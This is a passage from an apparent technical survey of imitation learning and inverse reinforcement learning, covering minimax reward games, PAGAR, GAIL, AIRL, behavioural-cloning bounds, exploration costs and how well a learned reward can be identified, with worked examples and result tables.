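is enough, where σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, |R| is the size of the reward class and ε is the permitted imitation gap. Squaring the number of candidate rewards therefore doubles the recordings required. Their lower bound, which applies to any algorithm, contains σ_E²/ε² but not log|R|, so a better algorithm might not have to pay for a larger class in this way.

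Halving the error in either of these bounds requires four times as many recordings. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, show that twice as many are enough to halve the error in a modified game, which penalises the reward player for large rewards and the learner for departing from a reference policy. Their result does not bound the imitation gap itself.

### Another environment

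All the returns in the argument depend on one set of transition probabilities. In the earlier building example, when the door to B is on the right, a learner that always takes the right-hand door matches the expert under every reward. If someone swaps the doors, the same policy leads to A.

The learner can instead play a new game in the new building and compare its own visits there with the expert's visits in the old one. This works well after the swap, because a learner that goes left makes 1 discounted visit to the corridor and 9 to B, as the expert did. It therefore earns as much as the expert did under any reward that depends only on the place.

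It doesn't work when B is blocked. The expert's policy is no longer available, and v\* can be negative. Let c and a be the learner's discounted visits to the corridor and to A, which add up to 10. Its margin over the expert's old return is

(c − 1)·r(corridor) + a·r(A) − 9·r(B)

The worst reward in [−1, 1] is −1 in the corridor and in A, and 1 in B. The margin is then −(c − 1) − a − 9 = −18, however the learner divides its time between the corridor and A. The learner therefore has no reason in the game to prefer either one.

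### When the learner is sure to beat the expert

The minimax theorem also shows when v\* is positive. If the reward class is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, the theorem gives

v\* = min_f max_π [ J(π, f) − J(π_E, f) ]

For a fixed reward f, the inner maximum is the expert's shortfall, which is the best possible return minus the expert's return. It is zero when the expert is optimal for f and positive otherwise. v\* is the smallest shortfall over all rewards in the class, so it is zero if the expert is optimal for at least one of them and positive otherwise.

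A single degenerate reward makes v\* zero, because every expert is optimal under it. So although degenerate rewards can't make the learner do worse than the expert, they rule out a guarantee of doing better. Many reward classes automatically contain a degenerate reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, for example, assume that the class includes −f whenever it includes f. An equal mixture of the two is the zero reward, so the value of their game is 0.

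Suppose the two rooms have one feature, "light", which is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, and the expert goes to A. In Syed and Schapire's game the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so with one feature the reward player must give light a weight of 1. The learner goes to B and beats the expert by 9. The table shows what happens if the designer adds a second feature, which is either zero everywhere or the negative of light. The weight on light is w, and p is again the learner's chance of going to B.

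| Features | Payoff | Worst payoff | Best p | v\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9p | 9p | 1 | 9 |
| Light and zero | 9pw | 0 | any | 0 |
| Light and its negative | 9p(2w − 1) | −9p | 0 | 0 |

With the zero feature, the learner can no longer guarantee an improvement, but it still risks nothing by going to B. With the negative of light, the reward player can again build the zero reward by setting w = ½. It can also make B worse than A by setting w = 0, so the learner can only copy the expert. Syed and Schapire note that whenever every feature is listed together with its negative, v\* becomes zero and the algorithm mimics the expert.

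The guaranteed margin of 9 came entirely from the designer's belief that light is good. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a policy as partly ignoring the suboptimal expert and exploiting prior knowledge of the reward instead. But the expert may have gone to A because it wanted to sleep in the dark. In that case, the true reward is −1 in B, which is outside the class, and the learner loses 9 instead of gaining 9. A smaller class can allow a larger guaranteed margin, but it is also more likely to leave out the true reward.

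### Fitting the data and doing the task

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) objects to imitation based on inferred rewards because a learner that matches the data closely may still fail at the task. It defines a task by a set of acceptable policies, and calls a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The reward that best fits the demonstrations may not be task-aligned, especially if there are few demonstrations or if the expert gave them in a different environment.

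Zhou and Li quote a bound by Viano and colleagues that applies when the environments differ. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward may lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, but returns can differ by at most 20, so the bound guarantees nothing once the transition probabilities differ by more than about 11 percentage points.

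Zhou and Li's method, PAGAR (short for "Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward"), changes the game in two ways. The adversary may choose only rewards that fit the expert reasonably well, meaning that the expert's shortfall is at most some number d. And the learner's score is its regret, the difference between the best possible return and its own:

Regret(π, f) = max_π′ J(π′, f) − J(π, f)

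The learner picks the policy whose worst regret over the permitted rewards is smallest. Regret is the expert's shortfall plus the imitation gap. At d = 0 the shortfall is zero, so regret equals the imitation gap and the learner solves the ordinary game on the set of feasible rewards. That set always includes constant rewards, but every policy has zero regret under them, so they don't affect the learner's choice, just as in the imitation game.

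When d is positive, the learner may depart from the expert. In the two rooms, with an expert that goes to B and rewards in [−1, 1], the reward player can make B better than A by up to 2, which gives a regret of 18(1 − p). It can also make A slightly better than B, as long as the expert's shortfall stays within d, which gives a regret of up to pd. The worst regret is smallest when the two are equal, so

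p = 18 / (18 + d)

At d = 2 the learner goes to B 90 percent of the time. At d = 18 the set contains every reward in [−1, 1], and the learner picks a door at random, regardless of what the expert did. In the imitation game, the learner copies the expert even when the class contains all these rewards. PAGAR must restrict the adversary because, as Zhou and Li observe, no policy can perform well under both a reward and its negative.

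The set also needs a bound on the size of the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example with three actions in which, without a bound, some feasible reward makes the worst-case objective diverge for every policy. The same can happen when B is blocked if the permitted rewards are those that were feasible in the original building, because the difference between r(A) and r(corridor) can then be arbitrarily large in either direction. With rewards in [−1, 1], the smallest worst-case regret is 9, which the learner achieves by tossing a coin between A and the corridor. The imitation game didn't favour any policy here, because every policy fell equally far short of the expert's old return.

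The main argument for PAGAR relies on a gap between acceptable and unacceptable policies. Suppose every unacceptable policy has a regret of at least D under some task-aligned reward in the set. The designer chooses the set so that the expert's regret is at most d under every reward in it. If d is smaller than D and the learner can choose the expert's policy, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also has a regret below D under every reward in the set, so it must be acceptable. Zhou and Li prove a more general version, and expect its conditions to hold more easily for tasks that end in either success or failure, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles.

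We can't tell from this argument which reward is task-aligned. Zhou and Li say they aim to get around reward ambiguity rather than resolve it. The designer also has to choose d without knowing D. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow set and adjusting it based on how well the learner does.

A small example illustrates the choice. One action leads to the goal with certainty, and the other leads to a side state from which the agent reaches the goal only 24.8 percent of the time. The agent must reach the goal with a probability of at least one half, so it can take the side route at most 66 percent of the time. Each candidate reward mixes a reward for being in the side state with a reward for being at the goal. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the side state, so the policy that is optimal for its reward always takes the side route and fails. PAGAR also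 fails if it permits only rewards that fit almost as well. The best-fitting reward scores about 2.8, and PAGAR succeeds once it also permits rewards that score as low as 1.1.

In larger problems, PAGAR trains the learner's policy, called the "protagonist", alongside an "antagonist" policy that maximises the current reward and stands in for the best possible policy. The algorithm then changes the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the expert well enough.

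Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with GAIL and with VAIL, a variant of GAIL that limits how much information the classifier can use. They tested the combinations in small mazes with random layouts, where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, and in some tests with just one, the versions with PAGAR needed fewer steps in the environment to learn good policies than the originals did. This may be partly because the protagonist also learns from the antagonist's trajectories.

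Zhou and Li then used ten demonstrations from one maze to train agents in three different mazes, a kind of change for which the ordinary game offers no guarantee. They report that PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn.

The gains were smaller in simulated robot control, where performance is a matter of degree. PAGAR mostly reached the same final performance as the methods it was built on, but in fewer rounds of training. IQ-Learn beat it by a large margin on one task. Zhou and Li also tested PAGAR without interaction with the environment, combined with a method called RECOIL. PAGAR raised the average score on three of four tasks and left the fourth unchanged at 108.4. The largest increase was from 80.8 to 92.9, on a task where RECOIL's own scores had a spread of 17.6 across four runs.

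## Solving the game in large environments

In each round of Syed and Schapire's game, the learner finds an optimal policy for the current reward. This takes almost no time in an environment with two rooms. For a simulated robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, it can take millions of steps of trial and error, and the reward changes every round. Methods for large environments differ mainly in how much they optimize the policy before the reward changes again.

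One family of methods keeps the best response. The reward player makes a no-regret update, and the learner then solves for the best policy under the new reward. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works this way, with an entropy bonus added to the learner's objective. In the example where the expert goes to B 60 percent of the time, the learner's best response without the bonus is to go always to A or always to B, so its policy keeps jumping between the two, and only the average over many rounds resembles the expert. With the bonus, the best response is a single random policy that changes smoothly with the reward. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al.) recommends the bonus for this reason.

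The other family updates the policy and the reward together in small steps. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, both players use mirror descent, which moves towards improvement but penalises distance from the current choice. For the learner, this means multiplying the probability of each action by exp(η·Q(s, a)) and rescaling, where Q is the return expected after the action under the current policy and reward, and η is a small step size. Suppose the learner picks each door with probability ½ and the current reward is 1 in B, −1 in A and 0 in the corridor. Q is 9 for the door to B and −9 for the door to A, so with η = 0.01 the update multiplies the odds of choosing B by exp(0.18) ≈ 1.2. This raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.545, whereas a best response would raise it to 1.

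To take a small step, the learner only has to estimate how good its current policy is, so it never has to solve a whole decision problem. The paper proves that in finite environments, the learner's total shortfall under the worst reward grows only as √K over K episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. Both rates leave out an error due to the limited number of recordings.

### A classifier as the reward player

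Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes small steps. Ho and Ermon first asked which policy results from inferring a reward, with some penalty on the choice of reward, and then optimising that reward. They proved that this policy stays as random as possible while keeping its occupancy measure close to the expert's, and that the penalty determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the two occupancy measures must match exactly. Allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of features gives the games of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire. For GAIL, Ho and Ermon chose a penalty under which closeness depends on how well a classifier can tell the learner from the expert.

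Let D(s, a) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The learner maximises the following expression and the classifier minimises it:

−E_π[log D(s, a)] − E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ · (entropy of π)

Each E is a discounted sum along the trajectories of the named policy, and λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The best classifier is D = d_π / (d_π + d_πE), the learner's share of all visits to the state-action pair. With this classifier, the first two terms equal a constant minus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two occupancy measures match.

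Both players are neural networks, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly, so that it separates the learner's pairs from the expert's a little better.
3. Give the learner a reward of −log D(s, a), which is high for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.
4. Improve the policy by one step of TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities can move at once.

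In the two-room example, if the expert always goes to B and the learner goes there half the time, the learner's discounted visits to the corridor, A and B are 1, 4.5 and 4.5, and the expert's are 1, 0 and 9. The best classifier outputs ½, 1 and ⅓, so the rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. The learner then starts going to B more often, and the reward in B falls towards 0.69, the same as in the corridor. Once the learner stops entering A, the classifier has no examples from there, so its output for A is arbitrary. These rewards are never negative, which causes the survival bias in tasks that can end early.

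Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on a known reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. These are some of the average returns:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
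| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (arm with a target) | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On most tasks, GAIL came close to the expert with far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than a random policy, which scores about −43. When the two older games used the same neural network policies as GAIL, they reached only about 5,100 on Humanoid, so GAIL's richer reward class made a large difference.

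GAIL needs fewer demonstrations but much more interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, 80 demonstrations contain about 4,000 state-action pairs, while training used 75 million (1,500 rounds of 50,000). Ho and Ermon note that TRPO needed a comparable amount of interaction to train the experts from the true reward.

### What interaction buys

Behavioural cloning needs no interaction at all. *Of Moments and Matching* compares its guarantees with those of the imitation game, and adds a third kind of method in which the learner can ask the expert what to do. Swamy and colleagues describe all three as games over "moments", the quantities on which the learner has to match the expert. For episodes of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

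| What the learner matches | What it needs | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | recordings and the environment | εT |
| Values of actions in the expert's states | recordings only | εT² |
| Values of actions in its own states | the environment and an expert who answers questions | ερT |

The error ε is how far the learner is from equilibrium in each game, relative to the size of that game's payoffs. When the learner acts in the environment, the adversary picks a reward of at most 1 per step, so the errors over T steps add up to the order of εT. Without interaction, the learner can be compared with the expert only in the states the expert visits. The imitation gap can still be written as a sum over those states. Each term is the return from taking the expert's action once and then following the learner's policy, minus the return from following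 the learner's policy from the start. These returns cover all the remaining steps and can be as large as T, so the total error is on the order of εT².

In the last row, ρ is the most reward the learner can lose through one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover quickly and as large as T when the expert cannot recover at all.

The two learners that recordings of the expert can't tell apart show where the square comes from. Both leave a good state, worth 1 per step, with probability ε per step. For the one that comes straight back, each mistake costs one step, so the total loss is about εT. The other never comes back. By step t it has left with a probability of about εt, and adding this up over the episode gives roughly εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, lengthening the episode from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the first learner's loss from 0.1 to 1 and the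 second's from about 5 to 368. (The formula would give 500, but a learner can leave only once.)

Interaction can show that a learner isn't returning to the expert's state, but it can't help if returning is impossible. On a cliff, an error rate of κ in the expert's state leads to a performance gap of about κT²/2 over an episode of length T, however the learner was trained. To keep the gap proportional to T, the learner's error rate must fall as episodes get longer. Swamy and colleagues therefore warn that neither interactive method is a "silver bullet" for such problems.

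### Cloning an expert that the policy class contains

The calculation above keeps ε fixed while the episodes get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with the right training loss, ε often shrinks as episodes get longer, because longer recordings contain more evidence. Ten recordings of 100 steps show the expert staying put 1,000 times. A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 per step would produce such recordings about 37 percent of the time, and one that leaves with probability 0.01 almost never would. The recordings therefore rule out error rates much above 1 in 1,000. With ten recordings of 1,000 steps, the limit drops to about 1 in 10,000. The learner that never returns then loses about 5 in the short episodes and about 50 in the long ones, so the amount it loses grows in proportion to T rather than T².

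The loss that makes this work is the log loss, −log π(a|s) added up over all recorded steps. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to all the recorded actions together, so a small loss limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode. Older analyses counted the average share of wrong actions and assumed that each one could ruin the rest of the episode. Suppose the learner chooses from |Π| policies, one of which is the expert's, and has n recordings. If the expert is deterministic, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most on the order of

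R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R = T. The older bound was T² · log|Π| / n. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, a learner that can question the expert while acting can't improve on this in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the cloned policy's loss, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, didn't grow with the length of the task.

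The result requires the same policy to apply at every step. A learner with a separate policy for each step sees only n examples for each one, and its loss grows with T² again. For experts that act randomly, this growth can be unavoidable, although Foster and colleagues show that log-loss cloning still achieves linear growth under a condition similar to a small ρ. The policy class also has to contain the expert. Foster and colleagues extend their results to classes that don't, but they don't study that case thoroughly.

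Much of the remaining case for interaction comes from that last condition. In their lecture notes, Swamy and colleagues list three sources of ε: too few demonstrations, imperfect optimisation and a policy class that doesn't contain the expert's policy. More data reduces the first and more computing reduces the second, but neither helps with the third. A driving model without memory can't fully copy a driver who remembers a road sign from a minute ago, however many recordings it gets. Its ε stays fixed as the trips get longer, so its ability to recover from mistakes matters again.

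Another advantage is that a reward may be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data cloning needs depends on the size of the policy class, while a learner that plays the game has to search a class of rewards and learn how the environment behaves. A delivery driver's preferences might come down to a few weights on time, tolls and road type, but the resulting policy specifies a turn at every junction for every destination. The learner can find out about the junctions by driving, without more demonstrations.

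### A million leaves

The reward-matching bound of εT assumes that the learner can find a near-equilibrium policy, which can require an enormous amount of exploration. For example, in a binary tree of depth H, the agent starts at the root, goes left or right H times and ends at one of 2^H leaves. The expert always goes left. The reward class contains one reward for each leaf, which gives 1 at that leaf and 0 elsewhere.

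If the learner doesn't know where the paths lead, it can find out only by following them, and visiting one leaf reveals nothing about the others. Finding the rewarded leaf may therefore take on the order of 2^H episodes, which is more than a million for H = 20. The reward player can then move the reward to another leaf, and a learner that starts each best response from scratch has to search again. Swamy calls this "adversarial whack-a-mole" in his lecture slides, *Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A no-regret learner that updates its policy in small steps has the same problem, because it must eventually find the rewarded leaf if the reward player keeps choosing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses the example to prove that, with |A| actions per step and T steps per episode, both kinds of method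 may need on the order of |A|^T interactions to come within half of the best return.

But the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward, so it doesn't need to find the rewarded leaf. If the reward is at the expert's leaf, the demonstrations show how to reach it. If the reward is at any other leaf, the expert gets 0 and the learner can't do worse.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is enough in general. Over N rounds, let the learner's policies be π₁ to π_N and the rewards f₁ to f_N, and let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the policies at random. If the true reward r is in the class, then

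J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ average of [J(π_E, f_t) − J(π_t, f_t)] + Δ

where Δ is the reward player's average regret. The bound uses the same no-regret property as Syed and Schapire's guarantee, but the learner no longer has to make best responses. Its policies need to match the expert only on average, and none of them has to be optimal for anything.

### Starting from the expert's states

One way to match the expert is to start training episodes in the middle of a demonstration. In the tree, the learner starts at the last junction on the expert's path, tries both directions and keeps the better one. It then repeats this from each earlier junction in turn, following the choices it has already made at later ones. For H = 20, trying both directions at all 20 junctions takes 420 steps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues give two algorithms of this kind and prove that the number of interactions they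 need in each round grows only as a power of T.

The faster method has a weaker guarantee, because the bound on its imitation gap is again on the order of εT². A learner that always trains from the expert's states gets little practice at recovering after a mistake has taken it elsewhere. It still has an advantage over cloning, since it sees where its own later choices lead. For example, suppose a track has three rows, the agent is rewarded for staying out of the bottom one, and the expert always keeps to the middle. A learner that tends to slip down a row at step 2 can learn to move to the top row at step 1, so that the slip only takes it to the middle. A cloned policy would copy the expert and stay in the middle at step 1.

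To combine the two approaches, Swamy and colleagues proposed FILTER, which starts some episodes in the expert's states and the rest at the normal starting point. They tested it with 25 demonstrations per task and ten runs. Plain cloning already matched the experts in this setup, so they made the locomotion tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies much faster than a strengthened version of GAIL in four of five environments. Starting half the episodes in the expert's states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

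Most simulators can place a robot in any state, but this is rarely possible in the real world. Ren and colleagues avoid having to do so by training the learner on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's recordings, so that it learns early which states are good. On a set of simulated control tasks, their methods needed less interaction than FILTER, GAIL-like methods and IQ-Learn, which derives the reward from learned action values. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a simple version of the same idea, adding the expert's steps to the learner's stored training experience. On four control tasks, the learner reached 90 percent of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. Ho and Ermon had used 25 million on most tasks of this type, though part of the difference is due to newer reinforcement learning algorithms that reuse old data. *Accelerating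 Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action when estimating how good the expert's states are, and reports a significant speed-up.

This works less well if the learner can't do what the expert does. Suppose the learner in the tree can't take the expert's final left turn, and the right turn there leads to a penalty. Its best option may be in a part of the tree that the expert never visited, where the learner hasn't practised. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives a condition under which starting from the expert's states still avoids losses that grow with T². Roughly, for any reward, the policy class must contain a policy that makes nearly the best improvement at the states where training starts. The paper also studies starting from states beyond the demonstrations. In his slides, Swamy suggests finding such states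 in recordings of less skilled behaviour.

### The game as maximum likelihood

With entropy regularisation, the game is closely related to an ordinary statistical estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), work out exactly how. They consider episodes of fixed length without discounting, and multiply the entropy bonus by a positive number β. The reward player in the game then minimises

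J\*(r) − (the expert's average return in the recordings under r)

where J\*(r) is the largest sum of return and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. Maximum likelihood instead selects the reward whose softmax policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

To compare them, start from the softmax policy, for which β·log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the reward plus the expected value of the next state, each recorded step satisfies

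−β·log π(a|s) = V(s) − r(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

In a deterministic environment, these equations sum along a recording to V(s₀) minus the total reward, because the expected value of each next state cancels the V(s) of the following step. With a fixed starting state, this is what the reward player minimises. If transitions are random, the sum also contains terms V(s′) − E[V(s′)], which measure how lucky the expert was. These average to zero over infinitely many recordings, so the two methods agree with unlimited data, but with finitely many recordings they are guaranteed to agree only in deterministic environments.

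The leftover terms also affect how hard the problem is to solve. For any one policy, return plus entropy bonus is linear in the reward, and the maximum of many linear functions is convex. The reward player's objective is therefore convex, so if the reward class is also convex, any local minimum is a global minimum and an algorithm can't get stuck in a worse one. Maximum likelihood loses this property when the environment is random.

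Conversely, behavioural cloning with log loss over a class of policies p is the same problem as the game with rewards β·log p(a|s), even in a stochastic environment. Cloning and the game can therefore be seen as one method with different reward classes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then bound the error after n demonstrations. Their main theorem requires that:

- the rewards are weighted sums of d known features, with bounded features and weights;
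- any change in the weights changes the resulting behaviour, so no combination of features amounts to potential shaping;
- n is above a threshold that depends on the problem.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the squared error in the weights is of order 1/n, where errors count more if they affect behaviour more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution of trajectories to the learner's, which measures how much the two differ, is also of order 1/n. Earlier analyses gave only 1/√n for the comparable quantity. If the expert isn't optimal for any reward in the class, the bound still applies, but to the error beyond that of the best reward in the class. There is also a proof that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the class.

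These bounds are on squared quantities, so the imitation gap may shrink more slowly. If an expert goes to B 90 percent of the time, an estimate from 100 recordings is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 recordings. With n recordings, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, but the loss in return depends on the error itself, which falls as 1/√n.

The paper contains no experiments, but its theory suggests when to use which method. If a few features can express the expert's reward but the expert's policy is hard to write down, the game should need fewer demonstrations than cloning. Cloning is the better choice when the policy is simple but no reward in the class produces it. For stochastic environments, it is unknown whether any algorithm can make the best use of the data and also run in reasonable time.

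### Keeping the training stable

Convexity in the reward is of limited help when both players are neural networks trained on noisy samples. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), adversarial training can fail by diverging, collapsing onto a narrow range of behaviour, or circling the equilibrium without reaching it. Ren and colleagues observed a related pattern in the first 100,000 steps of training with small updates. Each time the learner improved under the current reward, the adversary found another difference from the expert and the gap widened again.

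Some of the trouble comes from the classifier. GAIL's reward, −log D, has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the classifier gives a 1 percent chance that a step came from the learner, and 13.8 when it gives one in a million. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that classifiers often become overconfident early in training and may then give enormous rewards for poor actions. A classifier with too little training gives noisy rewards, and the learner can exploit its mistakes. To address these problems, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the reward to a fixed range, updates the classifier several times for each policy update, and trains it on stored examples from earlier rounds as well as new ones.

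Other remedies change the game. The simulator paper adds a penalty for departing from a reference distribution, which gives its game a single equilibrium. The strengthened GAIL in the FILTER experiments replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the difference in average reward that the imitation game uses, and penalised classifiers whose output changes too abruptly. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies the formula for turning the classifier's output into a reward. GAIL's formula mainly encourages the learner to visit pairs that it visits less often than the expert does, whereas a common alternative also penalises pairs that it visits too often. Researchers had derived such formulas from theory without considering stability, so the paper searches for a better one automatically, judging each candidate by how closely the trained policy matches the expert.

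Some methods do without the adversary. They tie the reward and the policy together and jointly improve their fit to the demonstrations. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) proposes one such method and attributes the instability of adversarial training to its minimax structure. The paper reports that its algorithm, PIRO, trains stably and achieves state-of-the-art imitation with high sample efficiency. If fit is measured by likelihood and the environment is deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence implies that such a method targets the same solution as the entropy-regularised game.

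## What can be learned about the reward itself

The imitation game produces a reward as well as a policy. The guarantees cover only the policy, so they don't justify treating the reward as the expert's own, whether to reuse it in another building or to describe what the expert wants. A short proof shows how little the reward player's side of the game reveals.

### The reward player's optimal choices

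Suppose the reward player commits to a reward before the learner chooses a policy. The learner's best payoff is then the expert's shortfall under that reward, which is the best possible return minus the expert's return. If the class of rewards is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, the minimax theorem implies that the smallest shortfall in the class equals the value of the game, v\*. So if v\* is zero, the expert is optimal under at least one reward in the class.

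- Every optimal choice has a shortfall of zero, so no policy beats the expert under it. It is therefore feasible.
- Every feasible reward in the class has a shortfall of zero, and no reward can have a smaller one. It is therefore an optimal choice.

So the reward player's optimal choices are exactly the feasible rewards in its class, including any degenerate ones. Solving the game perfectly narrows down the reward no further than Ng and Russell's 2000 condition. If v\* is positive, the optimal choices are instead the rewards that make the expert "least suboptimal", in the words of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

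Further play doesn't help either. Once the learner visits everything as often as the expert does, the payoff is zero under every reward, so the reward player gains nothing by choosing one reward over another.

The multiplicative-weights run in the two rooms is an extreme case. If the tie in the first round breaks towards B, the learner matches the expert in every round and the weights stay at ½. The learner's policy is then perfect, but the rewards for the two rooms are equal, so a second learner trained on them could choose either room. If the tie breaks towards A, the final weights slightly favour B, which is enough to make B the only optimal choice. The reward's usefulness to a second learner therefore depends on an arbitrary tie-break, although the first learner ends up with a good policy in both cases.

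### A classifier that can no longer tell them apart

The same thing happens in GAIL, where the reward comes from a classifier. When the learner's visits match the expert's, the best classifier outputs ½ for every state-action pair they visit, so the learner gets the same reward, −log ½ ≈ 0.69, for each of them. Fu and colleagues reject GAIL's classifier as a reward for this reason. The classifier's output for the unvisited room A is arbitrary. If it is 0.2, a second learner would get 1.61 per step in A and only 0.69 in B, so it would go to A.

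Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the learner's action probabilities into the classifier. In AIRL, D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, whereas in GAIL it was the probability that the step came from the learner. It has the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

and training adjusts only f. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus. When the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, D is ½ and exp f(s, a) equals π(a|s). By then π is the expert's policy, so

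f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s)

The classifier's output is the same everywhere, but f still depends on how often the expert takes each action. For an entropy-regularised expert who goes to B 90 percent of the time, f is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the door to B, ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the door to A, and 0 for staying in either room.

This f only restates the expert's policy. After someone swaps the doors, a learner trained on it would go to A nine times out of ten. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

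f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb any potential shaping. To see when this works, suppose that the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state. The softmax formula then gives log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V includes the entropy bonus. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

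The left side depends only on s, so if s can lead to either x or y, the right side must be the same for both. V − h therefore has the same value at x and y, and we say that two such states are linked. If chains of links connect all the states, V − h is constant everywhere, and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

The two rooms satisfy only part of this condition. The corridor leads to both A and B, which links them, so AIRL recovers the gap r(B) − r(A) ≈ 0.244. But no move leads into the corridor, so h and g can take any value there. A door from A back to the corridor would fix this, because A would then lead to both A and the corridor.

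Kang shows that AIRL needs all of the following, and that the ambiguity can return if any one is missing:

- the true reward and g depend only on the state;
- the environment is deterministic;
- chains of links connect all the states, and every state can follow some other state or itself;
- training reaches the exact equilibrium.

Random transitions cause two problems. The first is that the two sides may be impossible to match exactly, because h(s′) depends on which next state happens to follow and the expert's action probabilities don't. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that removes this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with an estimate of its average. The second problem, which the variant doesn't fix, is that the answer isn't unique, because two actions can lead to different next states with the same average of h.

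Cao and colleagues had already found that the linking condition isn't enough to identify the reward in random environments. If the only action can lead to any state, all the states are linked, yet watching the expert reveals nothing about it. They prove that the condition is enough if each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

### Training a second policy

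You can test a recovered reward directly by discarding the learner, changing the environment and training a new policy on the reward alone. Fu and colleagues did this in three settings. The simplest used random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, in which only one state gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

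In the second setting, a small maze, the agent had to pass a wall on its left side during training and on its right side during the test. Only AIRL with state-only rewards produced an agent that consistently reached the goal. Agents from the other methods, including a GAIL policy copied over from training, tended to take the old route, which was now blocked.

In the third setting, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. GAN-GCL in the table is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories. The returns are averages over five runs.

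| Source of the new policy | Return with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on AIRL's reward for states | 130.3 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's reward for states | −43.4 |
| Trained on GAN-GCL's reward for states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, copied without retraining | −58.8 |

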